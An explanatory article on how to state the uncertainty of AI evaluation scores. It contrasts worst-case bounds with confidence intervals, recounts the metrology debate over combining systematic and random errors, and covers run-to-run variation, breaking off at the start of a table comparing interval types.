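# Worst-Case Bounds and Typical Ranges in Reporting the Uncertainty of AI Evaluation Scores

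## What a plus-or-minus figure on a score can mean

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. An evaluator gives a model a set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, grades each attempt, and usually reports the average as the score. Some evaluators also report the score's uncertainty, in a form such as "70% ± 6". This notation comes from metrology, the science of measurement, where it has always had more than one meaning.

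A reader could take "70% ± 6" in at least three ways. It could mean that the true value cannot be below 64% or above 76%. It could mean that the evaluator used a method whose intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. Or it could mean that single runs of the test typically land about six points from their average.

A model that solves 140 of 200 tasks scores 70%, and all three readings can be true of this result. If the evaluator knows that the grader got at most 12 of the 200 verdicts wrong, the model actually solved between 128 and 152 tasks, or 64% to 76%. If the 200 tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, the 95% interval for the success rate on the whole pool runs from about 63.6% to 76.4%. If the evaluator ran the tasks in four random batches of 50, the batch scores would typically vary around 70% with a standard deviation of just under 6.5 points. Rounded to whole points,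 each of these comes out as "70% ± 6", but they describe different things and rest on different assumptions.

### The target quantity

Evaluators can say how wrong a score might be only after they define the target quantity, which is the value the score is meant to measure. In an AI evaluation, this is typically a model's success rate on all tasks of a stated kind, under stated conditions.

Metrologists call the quantity they intend to measure the measurand. Their standard guide, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), illustrates it with a steel bar. Someone who wants the length of a one-metre bar to the nearest micrometre must specify the temperature and pressure, because the bar expands and contracts by more than that. For a length to the nearest millimetre, neither needs to be specified. An AI evaluation score similarly depends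 on the test conditions: the prompt, the tools, the software, the grader and the computing budget. If a change of prompt can move a score by several points, "the model's success rate" is too vague a description of the measurand for a figure of ± 6.

The choice of tasks needs the same care. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions, and estimates the model's average over that population. Anthropic's plain-language summary of the paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), describes the aim as measuring the underlying skill apart from the "luck of the draw". The population is hypothetical, and test writers rarely sample their questions from any larger set. The resulting interval therefore applies to questions like the ones in the test, and deciding which questions are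 similar enough takes judgement.

An evaluator could also care only about the fixed list of questions. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The same score can estimate either, but the intervals differ. When NIST compared models on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they included the uncertainty from selecting the questions. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

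Suppose, in the running example, that the model always gives the same answer to the same task and the grader makes no mistakes. The 70% score is then exact for those 200 tasks and needs no plus-or-minus figure, but as an estimate for tasks of that kind in general, it still carries the full sampling uncertainty.

### Random and systematic error

JCGM's official vocabulary defines random error as the component of error that "varies in an unpredictable manner" when someone repeats the measurement. Averaging more results reduces it. For example, an evaluator who happens to draw an easy set of 200 tasks gets a score that is too high, and another draw might give a score that is too low.

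JCGM defines systematic error as the component of error that stays constant, or changes predictably, across repetitions. Averaging does not remove it. For example, a grader that rejects correct answers because of their formatting lowers the score on every run by a similar amount.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, describes such a case. Three older models scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing. They had not followed the required answer format, and the grading rule gave no points for such answers. Whether this counts as an error again depends on the target quantity. It does if the evaluator wanted to measure scientific knowledge, but not if the evaluator wanted to know how often the model returns a correct answer in a usable form.

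Systematic effects can outweigh the printed uncertainty. Over 16 runs, Epoch AI measured 0.55 ± 0.03 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the developer had reported 65% on the same test. Epoch AI believes that different evaluation settings explain the gap, but could not trace the exact cause because those who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt and the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary). Another 16 runs under the same settings would not have closed the ten-point gap. In a later newsletter, Epoch AI notes that every stage of the benchmarking pipeline involves choices that can change the result.

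An evaluator can correct for a recognised systematic effect and include the uncertainty of the correction. JCGM points out that an unrecognised effect adds to the error of the result but cannot be included when evaluating the result's uncertainty. The calculation that follows covers only random error.

### From 140 solved tasks to an interval

If each solved task scores 1 and each failed task scores 0, the mean of the 200 scores is 0.70. The 140 solved tasks each score 0.30 above the mean, and the 60 failed tasks each score 0.70 below it.

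The standard deviation is the root-mean-square distance of the individual results from their mean. Squaring the distances gives 0.09 for a solved task and 0.49 for a failed one. The average of the squares is (140 × 0.09 + 60 × 0.49) / 200 = 0.21, and the square root of 0.21 is 0.458. For right-or-wrong scores there is a shortcut, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share solved. (Statisticians often divide by 199 instead of 200 here, which changes the answer to 0.459. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, here about 0.65.)

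The standard error answers a different question: how much would the average score vary if the evaluator repeated the whole test on fresh samples of tasks? When results are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. The sum of n results therefore has n times the variance of one result. Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides the variance by n², which leaves the variance of one result divided by n. Taking the square root gives

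standard error = standard deviation / √n = 0.458 / √200 = 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points.

To turn a standard error into an interval, evaluators usually rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so Miller gives the 95% confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the example, this is 70% ± 6.4 points, or about 63.6% to 76.4%. This formula needs correcting when tasks are few or related to each other, or when the score is close to 0% or 100%.

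The standard deviation and the standard error behave quite differently as the number of tasks in a test grows. In the table, the score stays at 70% and only the number of tasks changes.

| Tasks | Solved | Standard deviation per task | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 0.458 | 6.5 | 57.3% to 82.7% |
| 200 | 140 | 0.458 | 3.2 | 63.6% to 76.4% |
| 800 | 560 | 0.458 | 1.6 | 66.8% to 73.2% |
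| 3,200 | 2,240 | 0.458 | 0.8 | 68.4% to 71.6% |

Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the standard error. The standard deviation does not change, because it measures how much results vary from task to task, and adding tasks does not reduce that variation. In a real test, the estimate of the standard deviation would fluctuate at first and then settle. For normally distributed observations, JCGM puts the uncertainty of that estimate at about 24% with 10 observations and about 10% with 50.

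### One sign, several multiples

An evaluator who has the standard error can still report it in more than one way. NIST's guide to reporting uncertainty gives the example of a 100-gram mass standard with a standard uncertainty (an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation) of 0.35 milligrams. The laboratory may report the 0.35, which corresponds to a confidence level of about 68%, or double it and write ± 0.70, for about 95%. In a JCGM example, a machinist reports a length as 10.11 ± 0.04 millimetres and means only a fifty-fifty chance that the length is in that range. The guide advises against using the ± sign for a bare standard uncertainty, since readers traditionally associate it with a high level of confidence.

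AI evaluators do not all use the same multiple of the standard error. Epoch AI states that the "confidence interval" in its main chart is plus or minus one standard error, though many readers would expect an interval with that label to be about twice as wide. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, reports that when plots from AI laboratories include error bars, the bars mostly show one standard error and are often not clearly labelled. Arawjo found 95% intervals in only one report, from the evaluation organisation METR.

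The ambiguity is substantial for a score of "70% ± 6". If the ± 6 marks a 95% interval, the score fits 140 tasks solved out of 200. If it is one standard error, the score fits 35 tasks solved out of 50, and the 95% interval runs from 57% to 83%.

Researchers can remedy this with a few words of description. According to the author checklist printed with *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), they should state whether an error bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error, how they calculated it, and which sources of variation it covers. NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations is less specific. It recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. Either is better than a score alone, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will misjudge the uncertainty by a factor of about two.

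### Worst-case bounds and typical ranges

Behind the different multiples lie two conventions that no multiplication can turn into each other.

A worst-case bound is a claim of the form "if the assumptions are true, then a ≤ θ ≤ b", where θ is the target quantity and a and b are its lower and upper limits. It involves no probability. In the example of the imperfect grader, the assumption was that at most 12 of 200 verdicts were wrong, and the range of 64% to 76% follows by counting. If 20 verdicts were wrong, the true figure could lie anywhere from 60% to 80%, and a reader could not tell this from the printed result. Weaker assumptions give wider bounds. With no assumptions, the bound on a success rate is 0% to 100%, which is always correct but uninformative.

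In practice, people often mean something slightly less strict. JCGM discusses limits for which the probability of containing the value "for all practical purposes is equal to one", and gives the example of a handbook entry on the thermal expansion of copper whose error "should not exceed" a stated amount. JCGM also describes a related regulatory limit, the maximum permissible error, which is the most extreme error that a specification or regulation allows an instrument to have. This is a requirement, so a faulty instrument can violate it.

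A typical range is an interval given with a probability, such as 95%, and a statement of what that probability refers to. It also needs assumptions, such as that the tasks are independent draws from the population of interest. The most common kind is the confidence interval, where the probability describes the procedure. If many evaluators each drew 200 fresh tasks and calculated an interval the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the target quantity, a share called the procedure's coverage. Any single interval, such as 63.6% to 76.4%, either contains the target quantity or does not.

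The probability may instead express a degree of belief about the target quantity, based on everything the evaluator knows. JCGM uses the term "confidence interval" only when, among other conditions, every component of the uncertainty comes from the statistical analysis of repeated observations. When some components rest on judgement, it uses "level of confidence". Arawjo considers the distinction largely irrelevant to practical decisions and notes that the two kinds of interval typically converge in large datasets. That is reasonable for 200 right-or-wrong results, but less convincing once an evaluator widens the interval to allow for something like the effect of untested prompts. The "95%" then depends partly on the evaluator's opinion, which repeating the test with the same prompt would not check.

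The evaluator also has to say what would vary between repetitions, because the range will differ depending on whether each repetition uses new tasks, new attempts at the same tasks, or new attempts under a different prompt.

Raising the probability does not turn a typical range into a worst-case bound. Three standard errors on either side of 70% give a range of 60.3% to 79.7%. Even if every assumption held, about three tests in a thousand would still produce an interval that misses the target quantity, according to the normal approximation.

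### Two meanings of "worst case"

In measurement, the worst case is the largest possible error in the result, but in AI safety and engineering the term often means the model's worst performance on any input. The two meanings are easy to confuse because both sound like a guarantee against bad surprises.

Suppose 20 of the 200 tasks involve reading a spreadsheet, and the model fails all of them. Its overall score can still be 70%, and an evaluator who checks every verdict by hand can know that score exactly for those 200 tasks. The worst-case measurement error is then zero, even though the model's worst-case performance is total failure on one kind of work. NIST found a milder contrast in real data, where a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of problems about simple tables and a set about logical fallacies. Results on the table problems were more consistent for any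 given question but varied more from question to question. Nearly equal averages can therefore result from different patterns of failure, which a narrower interval around the average would not reveal.

An evaluator who cares about the poorest performance has to make it the quantity being estimated, for example as the lowest success rate on any of a list of task types. That quantity needs its own plus-or-minus figure, which can again be a worst-case bound or a typical range. JCGM warns metrologists about a similar confusion between evaluating the uncertainty of a result and "assigning a safety limit to some quantity".

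## Why metrology moved from safe limits to standard uncertainties

Metrologists used to give random error as a standard deviation or a confidence interval and systematic error as a maximum, both in the same report. Since 1980, official international advice has been to express both as standard deviations and combine them into one figure. Critics objected that the combined figure can understate how wrong a result might be. AI evaluators face the same choice when they want to widen a sampling interval to allow for a faulty grader or different software.

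### Keeping the two kinds of error apart

In *Realistic Evaluation of the Precision and Accuracy of Instrument Calibration Systems* (1963), Eisenhart, a statistician at the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS), gave the reasons for reporting random and systematic error separately. A calibration laboratory can find the standard deviation of its process by repeating the measurement, but repetition does not reveal a constant error, so the laboratory has to judge what "credible bounds" to put on it. The narrower the bounds, the less sure the experimenter can be that they hold. Eisenhart concluded that confidence limits with a definite confidence level cannot express the inaccuracy of a result, except in the rare cases where systematic error is negligible next to random error.

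Eisenhart gives the example of a person who adds up 20 outstanding cheques, ignores the cents and gets $312. Adding 50 cents per cheque brings the estimate to $322. No cheque can be off by more than 50 cents, so the total cannot be off by more than $10. This worst-case bound is very pessimistic because it allows for every cheque being off by the maximum in the same direction. If the errors were independent and spread evenly between −50 and +50 cents, the estimate would be within $2.53 of the true total with 95% probability.

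Strictly speaking, the second calculation does not apply, because the cheques are already written and each rounding error is fixed. Prices like $2.98 also make some errors more common than others. Eisenhart still thought it reasonable to act on the narrower figure and to investigate any difference of more than $2.53 from the bank statement. But that figure depends on the assumed distribution of the errors. For distributions that cluster around zero, Eisenhart's table gives 95% limits between $1.46 and $2.19, depending on their exact shape. Anyone who combines systematic errors in this way should therefore state which distribution they assumed.

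Eisenhart also advised against combining the bounds on systematic error with the standard deviation, by any method. A process with a standard deviation of 0.25 and a constant bias of 0.97 has a root-mean-square error of about 1, and so does an unbiased process with a standard deviation of 1. Eisenhart considered the first more accurate for most purposes, but a single index would not show the difference.

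This was common advice. Colclough (1987), in *Two Theories of Experimental Error*, reproduces a 1980 code of practice by Campion, Burns and Williams as a representative example. The code required experimenters to estimate each systematic component as a maximum and to keep random and systematic components separate throughout the calculation. It "deprecated" a single overall figure and allowed one only alongside the two separate figures.

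### Recommendation INC-1 and the GUM

In 1977, metrologists had no international consensus on how to express uncertainty. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), the highest authority in metrology, asked its technical bureau, the BIPM, to develop a recommendation with the national laboratories. The bureau sent a questionnaire to 32 of them, and 21 had replied by early 1979. Almost all wanted an internationally accepted procedure, but they disagreed on which one. Meanwhile, a report from the BIPM (1978) raised the question of whether "random" and "systematic" errors were fundamentally different.

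Experts from 11 national laboratories then drew up Recommendation INC-1 (1980). It sorts the components of uncertainty by how the experimenter evaluates them. Category A covers statistical methods, such as analysing repeated observations, and Category B covers all other methods, such as using a manufacturer's specification or general experience. The experimenter expresses components of both categories as standard deviations and combines them with the usual rule for variances. Anyone who then multiplies the total by a factor must state it. The CIPM approved the recommendation in 1981.

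The recommendation was only a brief outline. The full Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM) followed in 1993. JCGM now publishes it, and the 2008 edition remains part of the current set of guides, according to JCGM (2023). NBS was still reprinting Eisenhart's guidance after 1980, but its successor, NIST, adopted the new approach in October 1992.

The GUM drops the labels "random" and "systematic" for components of uncertainty because the same component can change from one to the other. Suppose an evaluator estimates a grader's error rate from 100 hand-checked answers. The estimate has a random error, since another 100 answers would give a slightly different rate. Once the evaluator uses the estimate to correct every later score, that error is the same in all of them, which makes it systematic.

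The standard error of a score is one example of a standard uncertainty. The GUM merges the standard uncertainties of all the components into a combined standard uncertainty, then multiplies this by a coverage factor, usually between 2 and 3, to get the expanded uncertainty. A factor of 2 gives a level of confidence of about 95% if the total error is roughly normal and the evaluator has enough data to estimate its spread well. JCGM cautions that the actual level is often rather uncertain, especially when it is close to 100%.

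### Two rules for adding up errors

Suppose the error in a score is a sum of separate errors, e = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ, each expressed in points of the score. If every error has a known limit, so that |eᵢ| ≤ aᵢ, then

|e| ≤ |e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ| ≤ a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ,

because a sum cannot be larger than its parts would be if they all had the same sign. This is the sum of absolute limits. It holds whether or not the errors are related, and no smaller bound is possible without further assumptions, since every error might be at its limit in the same direction.

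The rule for standard uncertainties starts from the mean square of the total. For two errors that each average zero,

mean of (e₁ + e₂)² = mean of e₁² + mean of e₂² + 2 × mean of e₁e₂.

The first two terms on the right are the variances, u₁² and u₂². If the errors are uncorrelated, their positive and negative products cancel on average, so the last term is zero. The combined standard uncertainty is then √(u₁² + u₂²). With more errors, the evaluator squares all the standard uncertainties, adds the squares and takes the square root, which is why the rule is called the root-sum-square.

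The cancellation fails when errors share a cause. If the correlation coefficient is r, the last term equals 2ru₁u₂, and at r = 1 the two standard uncertainties add. JCGM gives the example of ten resistors calibrated against the same standard, which has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. The resistors have a combined standard uncertainty of 1 ohm when connected in series. The root-sum-square would give 0.32 ohms, which is wrong because any error in the standard affects all ten resistors equally.

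To include a limit in the root-sum-square, the evaluator first has to turn it into a standard deviation. If all that is known is that an error lies within ±a, JCGM's advice is to treat every value in that range as equally likely. The mean square of such an error is

(1/2a) × ∫ x² dx, taken from −a to a, = a²/3,

so its standard uncertainty is a/√3, or about 0.58a. If values near the middle are more likely than values near the limits, a triangular distribution may be more realistic, and the standard uncertainty is then a/√6, or about 0.41a. JCGM recommends collecting more data when a component obtained from limits makes up a significant part of the total.

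### One score, two totals

In the running example, the model solves 140 of 200 tasks, and its score of 70% has a standard error of 3.24 points. Suppose the evaluator also knows that grading errors shift the score by at most 2 points in either direction, and that differences in software shift it by at most 3. (Both limits are invented for illustration. An evaluator could measure such effects by regrading answers and rerunning the test.)

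| Component | What the evaluator knows | Adding limits (points) | GUM method (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tasks | Standard error 3.24 | 1.96 × 3.24 = 6.35 | 3.24 |
| Grader | Within ± 2 | 2 | 2/√3 = 1.15 |
| Software | Within ± 3 | 3 | 3/√3 = 1.73 |
| Combined | | 6.35 + 2 + 3 = 11.35 | √(3.24² + 1.15² + 1.73²) = 3.85 |
| Reported uncertainty | | ± 11.4 | 2 × 3.85 = ± 7.7 |

Adding limits gives a range of 58.6% to 81.4%, and the GUM method gives 62.3% to 77.7%.

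If the two limits hold, the wider range is guaranteed to contain the target quantity in at least 95% of repeated tests, whatever the grader and software errors are. Its actual coverage never falls below about 97.5%. When both errors are at their limits and together raise the score by 5 points, the range misses the target quantity only if sampling error raises the score by more than another 6.35 points, which happens about 2.5% of the time. When the two errors cancel out, the coverage is over 99.9%.

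The ± 11.4 is the sum of a hard limit of 5 points and the 6.35-point half-width of a 95% confidence interval. It is not a worst-case bound, because an unlucky sample of tasks can still produce a range that misses the true score. It also has no single definite probability, because its coverage depends on unknown errors. The ± 5 would be a true worst-case bound only if there were no sampling error, as with a fixed list of tasks and a model that never varies its answers.

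The narrower range has about a 95% probability of containing the target quantity if the grader and software errors are independent and equally likely to be anywhere within their limits. That probability describes what the evaluator knows, or an average over many evaluations with different graders and software. It does not apply to repeated tests with one grader and one software version, because their errors stay fixed. The range then contains the target quantity in about 98% of tests if the two errors cancel out, but in only about 80% if both are at their limits in the same direction.

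The independence assumption has a smaller effect in this case. Suppose the software cuts off long answers and the grader then rejects them, so that the two errors always rise and fall together. The GUM method then gives ± 8.7 instead of ± 7.7.

### The case for "realistic" values

The GUM's Annex E contrasts the "realistic" uncertainties of the new method with the "safe" ones of older methods, which laboratories often made deliberately large. JCGM argues that misstating uncertainty in either direction can cause harm. Users may trust a result too much if the laboratory understates its uncertainty, sometimes with disastrous consequences. Overstated uncertainty may lead them to buy more expensive instruments than they need, throw away good products or reject a competent laboratory's services.

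This argument is convincing for a figure that many people will use for different purposes. A wide interval can hide a real difference between two AI models, and a developer whose new model does worse on a safety test could use that interval to argue that nothing has changed. The argument is weaker when one known user faces one known decision. Someone deciding whether a dangerous capability is absent may have much more to lose if uncertainty is understated than if it is overstated. JCGM answers that users can multiply a realistic figure by a factor they state. Similarly, a regulator can openly set a guard band.

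JCGM also wants later users to be able to undo any enlargement of the uncertainty. A reader who sees "± 7.7, coverage factor 2" can divide by 2 and use the 3.85 in another calculation. With a bare "± 11.4", the reader cannot tell how much is sampling error and how much is an allowance for the grader. This objection applies to undocumented padding but not to worst-case limits as such, because an evaluator can follow Eisenhart and report the standard error and the limits separately, so that the reader has no enlargement to undo.

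JCGM also objects, correctly, that maximum bounds cannot be used in the root-sum-square formula, because the result has no clear meaning. Bounds can be added instead, as the cheques show, but the sum grows quickly. Ten components with limits of ± 1 each add up to ± 10, while the GUM method with a factor of 2 gives about ± 3.7. If the ten errors are independent and centred on zero, a total near 10 is extremely unlikely, and a reader who takes ± 10 as a guide to the likely error will greatly overestimate it.

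The advantage of the GUM method is smaller when there are few components. With just one, it can give a larger figure than the worst case. An error spread evenly within limits of ± 3 has a standard uncertainty of 1.73, and doubling that gives ± 3.5, which is outside the limits. This happens because the factor of 2 is meant for totals that are roughly normally distributed.

### Colclough's reply

Colclough, of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, wrote after INC-1 but before the GUM. He took the uncertainty of an experiment to be its largest possible or conceivable error, because scientists need to know this when they judge whether two results contradict each other. If two systematic errors each have limits of ± a, their sum can be as large as 2a. Someone who treats the limits as high-confidence limits of normal distributions will report only ± 1.41a. The GUM's later rule, with a factor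 of 2, gives ± 1.63a, still less than 2a.

Colclough examined the possible reasons for treating systematic errors as random, and rejected them all:

- **The mathematics of combining variances.** The last term in the formula disappears only if the errors are uncorrelated and average zero, which is exactly what the critics dispute.
- **Frequencies.** A barometer's zero error could be seen as a random draw from the zero errors of all barometers of that design. But those errors need not average zero, and some kinds of error only ever go in one direction.
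- **Degrees of belief.** An experimenter who does not know the sign of an error can centre a probability distribution on zero, but different experimenters will choose different distributions. In other fields, data gradually correct such starting assumptions. Nobody collects the data that would correct them for an uninvestigated systematic error.

JCGM defends the use of degrees of belief by arguing that experimenters who know enough to suspect a constant error, and to judge that it could matter, can describe that knowledge with a probability distribution, however simple. This is a fair way to express an opinion, but limits alone do not determine the distribution's shape. In Eisenhart's example, the choice of shape changed the 95% limits by a factor of about 1.7. The 80% coverage in the running example also supports Colclough's position. An evaluator who keeps using the same grader and software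 cannot count on the errors from those tools averaging out.

AI evaluations can also have one-directional errors. For example, a grader that rejects correct answers because of their formatting can only lower a score. JCGM suggests correcting for such errors by moving the estimate to the middle of the possible range. If the grader lowers the score by between 0 and 4 points, the evaluator would report 72% instead of 70% and treat the remaining grader error as within ±2 points. This centres the range of remaining error on zero, although the errors within it might still not average zero.

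Colclough also criticized the older practice, and thought that its followers often called errors systematic when they were partly random. Suppose someone estimates the average roll of a die from 100 throws, one of them made by a stranger. They would treat the stranger's throw statistically, like the other 99, rather than give it a worst-case allowance. Random error in a result borrowed from another laboratory is likewise still random, so fewer components need hard limits.

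For the rest, Colclough recommended calculating two extreme cases, one with the total systematic error at its upper limit and one at its lower limit, then adding the random error at a chosen confidence level to each. At the 95% level, this gives the ± 11.4 of the running example. Colclough wanted experimenters to quote the systematic and random parts as well as the total.

The limits depend on judgement, and Colclough admitted that they are often arbitrary in difficult cases. If the true software effect were 6 points instead of at most 3, neither range would have its claimed coverage, although the wider one would have more margin for the error.

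### Grabe's defence of worst-case limits

Objections continued after the GUM appeared. In the 2001 symposium paper *On measurement uncertainties derived from "Metrological Statistics"*, Grabe also adds worst-case limits for systematic error to a confidence interval for random error. Unlike Colclough, Grabe attaches no probability to the total, because part of it is not statistical. Grabe argues, there and on the website *Generalized Gaussian Error Calculus*, that experimenters know only that a systematic error is constant and lies within certain limits. A worst-case estimate uses that information without assuming anything more.

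Grabe also points to a long-standing puzzle in physics. Physicists estimate the fundamental constants by fitting them to many measurements at once with the method of least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared disagreements. The disagreement left after the fit has often been much larger than random error alone would produce, and physicists even discussed giving up the method. Constant biases in the measurements would explain the excess.

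They are a plausible explanation, but they do not show that adding limits is the right remedy. The excess would also appear if experimenters had set their limits too low or missed some effects, and then the sum of their stated limits could also be too small. The same problem arises with the ten-point gap between Epoch AI's score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the developer's, because nobody could trace its exact cause. An evaluator who had not thought of that cause would have had no limit to add for it.

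Grabe concedes that the method may overestimate uncertainty but considers this acceptable because metrology's purpose is to locate the true value reliably. That priority is reasonable for a national standards laboratory, but less obviously so for someone comparing two AI models, who also needs intervals narrow enough to tell the models apart.

Evaluators can report both figures. Fabbiano, Giaquinto and colleagues, in *Observations on the worst case uncertainty*, recommend calculating a worst-case uncertainty in addition to the standard uncertainty, and give equations for doing so in most practical situations. Both sides also agree on listing the components. INC-1 requires a complete list in any detailed report, and the 1980 code of practice called for one too. In the running example, a reader could calculate either total from this list: "70%; sampling standard error 3.24 points; grader error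 within ± 2; software effects within ± 3."

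## Standard deviation and coefficient of variation across repeated runs

A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so many evaluators run the whole test several times and report the mean score plus or minus the standard deviation of the run scores. This standard deviation describes how far a single run's score typically falls from the average of many runs on the same tasks. It doesn't include variation from the choice of tasks, because every run uses the same ones.

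### What varies from run to run

Language models choose their words partly at random, so their scores vary between runs. Evaluators can suppress this random choice by setting the sampling temperature to zero. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Across twelve combinations of model, agent software and temperature, the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The spread was no smaller at temperature zero, because rounding and the way servers process requests in parallel still change the output.

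One of these agents solved 31.4% of the tasks on average, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.0 points. The standard error for a single run of 500 tasks at that success rate is larger, about 2.1 points, because it also includes variation from the choice of tasks.

In the running example, three models could all average 140 solved tasks out of 200 and still vary very differently between runs:

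| Model's behaviour | Run-to-run standard deviation (points) | Standard error of one run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the same 140 tasks every time | 0 | 3.2 |
| Always solves 100, never solves 20, has an even chance on 80 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Has a 70% chance on every task | 3.2 | 3.2 |

For the second model, each of the 80 uncertain tasks has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the other tasks have none. The number of solved tasks therefore has a variance of 80 × 0.25 = 20 and a standard deviation of 4.5 tasks, or 2.2 points.

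Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the model's changing answers. For the second model, the variance per task is 0.21, of which 0.11 comes from differences between tasks and 0.10 from changing answers. If the evaluator averages K runs,

standard error = √((0.11 + 0.10/K) / 200).

Three runs reduce the standard error from 3.2 to 2.7 points, but reducing it below 2.3 requires more tasks, no matter how many runs are done.

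*MARCA* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses run-to-run standard deviations as error bars. It tested 14 models on 52 questions that require web searches, ran each question three times, and took the standard deviation of the three average scores. In one setting, Gemini 3 Flash scored 82.0 ± 0.5%. The ±0.5 correctly describes how closely the three runs agreed, but it doesn't show how much the score could differ on other questions of the same kind. If we assume the model's scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error from having only 52 questions would be 2.8 points, over five times the reported figure.

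For this reason, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, objects to confidence intervals built only from run-to-run variation. He accepts them only when the listed questions are all that matter, as in a driving theory test whose questions are public.

Run-to-run variation is still worth reporting. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University ask NIST to recommend reporting it, including for individual tasks. Failures that change from run to run are harder for developers to plan around than a fixed set. The standard deviation of the whole-test score can hide this instability, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. In *AgentLens* (2026), the scores from five runs of a coding agent had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, although the agent had both passes and failures on 16 of the 32 test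 items. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points for whole-test scores and 6.9 to 13.2 points for the same agent on a single task.

### How poorly a few runs determine the standard deviation

Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. If run scores are normally distributed, s is the standard deviation of n runs and σ is the true value, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs, this quantity falls between 0.0506 and 7.38 in 95% of cases. The 95% interval for σ therefore runs

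from s × √(2/7.38) = 0.52s to s × √(2/0.0506) = 6.3s.

*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (Pant, Newpane and colleagues, 2026) reports this interval as a caution about its own results, which come from three training runs. With ten runs, the interval narrows to between 0.69 and 1.83 times the sample standard deviation, and with 30 runs to between 0.80 and 1.34 times.

Three runs per model are therefore weak evidence for comparing how stable models are. The 56 standard deviations in MARCA range from 0.5 to 8.3 points, and Almeida and colleagues suggest that models with larger ones are more sensitive to randomness. Their root mean square is 3.6 points. If the true standard deviation were 3.6 points in every case, chance alone would typically produce estimates ranging from around 0.5 to around 8. Gemini 3 Flash may really be more stable, since all four of its standard deviations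 are 1.6 points or less.

Evaluators can estimate the standard deviation much more precisely, without extra runs, if they keep the results for each task. Wang estimates the variance of each task's score across runs, averages these variances and divides by the number of tasks to get the variance of the overall score. In three runs of the running example's second model, about 60 of the 200 tasks would be solved in only one or two runs. Each of these tasks has a sample variance of 1/3, and the rest have zero. The average is (60/200) × (1/3) = 0.1, so the estimated standard deviation is √(0.1/200), or 2.2 points. This estimate is typically off by about 3%, whereas one calculated from the three run totals is typically off by about half.

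The method assumes that task results vary independently within a run. If a search service fails for an hour and lowers many task scores at once, the task-level estimate will be too small, and only the run totals can show the extra variation.

### From a standard deviation to a range for single runs

When run scores are normally distributed and the evaluator knows their mean and standard deviation well, mean ± 2 standard deviations covers about 95% of single runs. Whole-test scores are often roughly normal because each combines many separate results. For the second model, this range is 65.5% to 74.5%.

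If we don't assume the scores are normally distributed, Chebyshev's inequality gives a weaker guarantee. For any distribution with a finite standard deviation σ, at most 1/k² of the runs can lie k or more standard deviations from the mean. Each such run has a squared distance of at least k²σ², so a larger share would make the average squared distance over all runs exceed σ², which is its value by definition. Mean ± 2 standard deviations therefore covers at least 75% of runs. To guarantee 95%, the range must be mean ± 4.5 standard deviations, which for the second model is 60% to 80%.

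Suppose a model scores 70% in nine of every ten runs, but an outage reduces the tenth to 40%. The mean is 67% and the standard deviation is 9 points. Mean ± 2 standard deviations is 49% to 85%, a range that includes 90% of the runs but describes none of them well. The bad runs are three standard deviations below the mean and make up 10% of the total, close to the 11% that Chebyshev's inequality allows. The inequality also requires the true mean and standard deviation, which can't be determined from three runs.

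Scores on single tasks are often far from normally distributed. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in web applications, a Gemini model scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70 in three attempts at an expense-claim task. The mean ± 2 standard deviations runs from −0.39 to 0.99, although no score can be negative. The author checklist printed with *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) warns against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values. It also advises authors who have not verified normality to call their bars "2-sigma" and not attach a confidence level.

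### The average, the next run and nearly all runs

An evaluator with a handful of runs can calculate three different intervals from them:

- **A confidence interval for the mean** estimates the average of infinitely many runs. Its half-width is t × s/√n, where t comes from Student's t distribution and allows for the uncertainty in s.
- **A prediction interval** is meant to contain the next single run. Its half-width is t × s × √(1 + 1/n), because the next run has its own deviation on top of the error in the estimated mean.
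- **A tolerance interval** is meant to contain at least a stated share of all runs, such as 95%, with a stated confidence. It is wider because it has to allow for errors in the estimated mean and standard deviation while covering many future runs, not just one.

The table gives their half-widths as multiples of the sample standard deviation, for normally distributed runs and 95% confidence.

| Runs | Mean of all runs | Next single run | At least 95% of all runs |
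|---|---|---|---|
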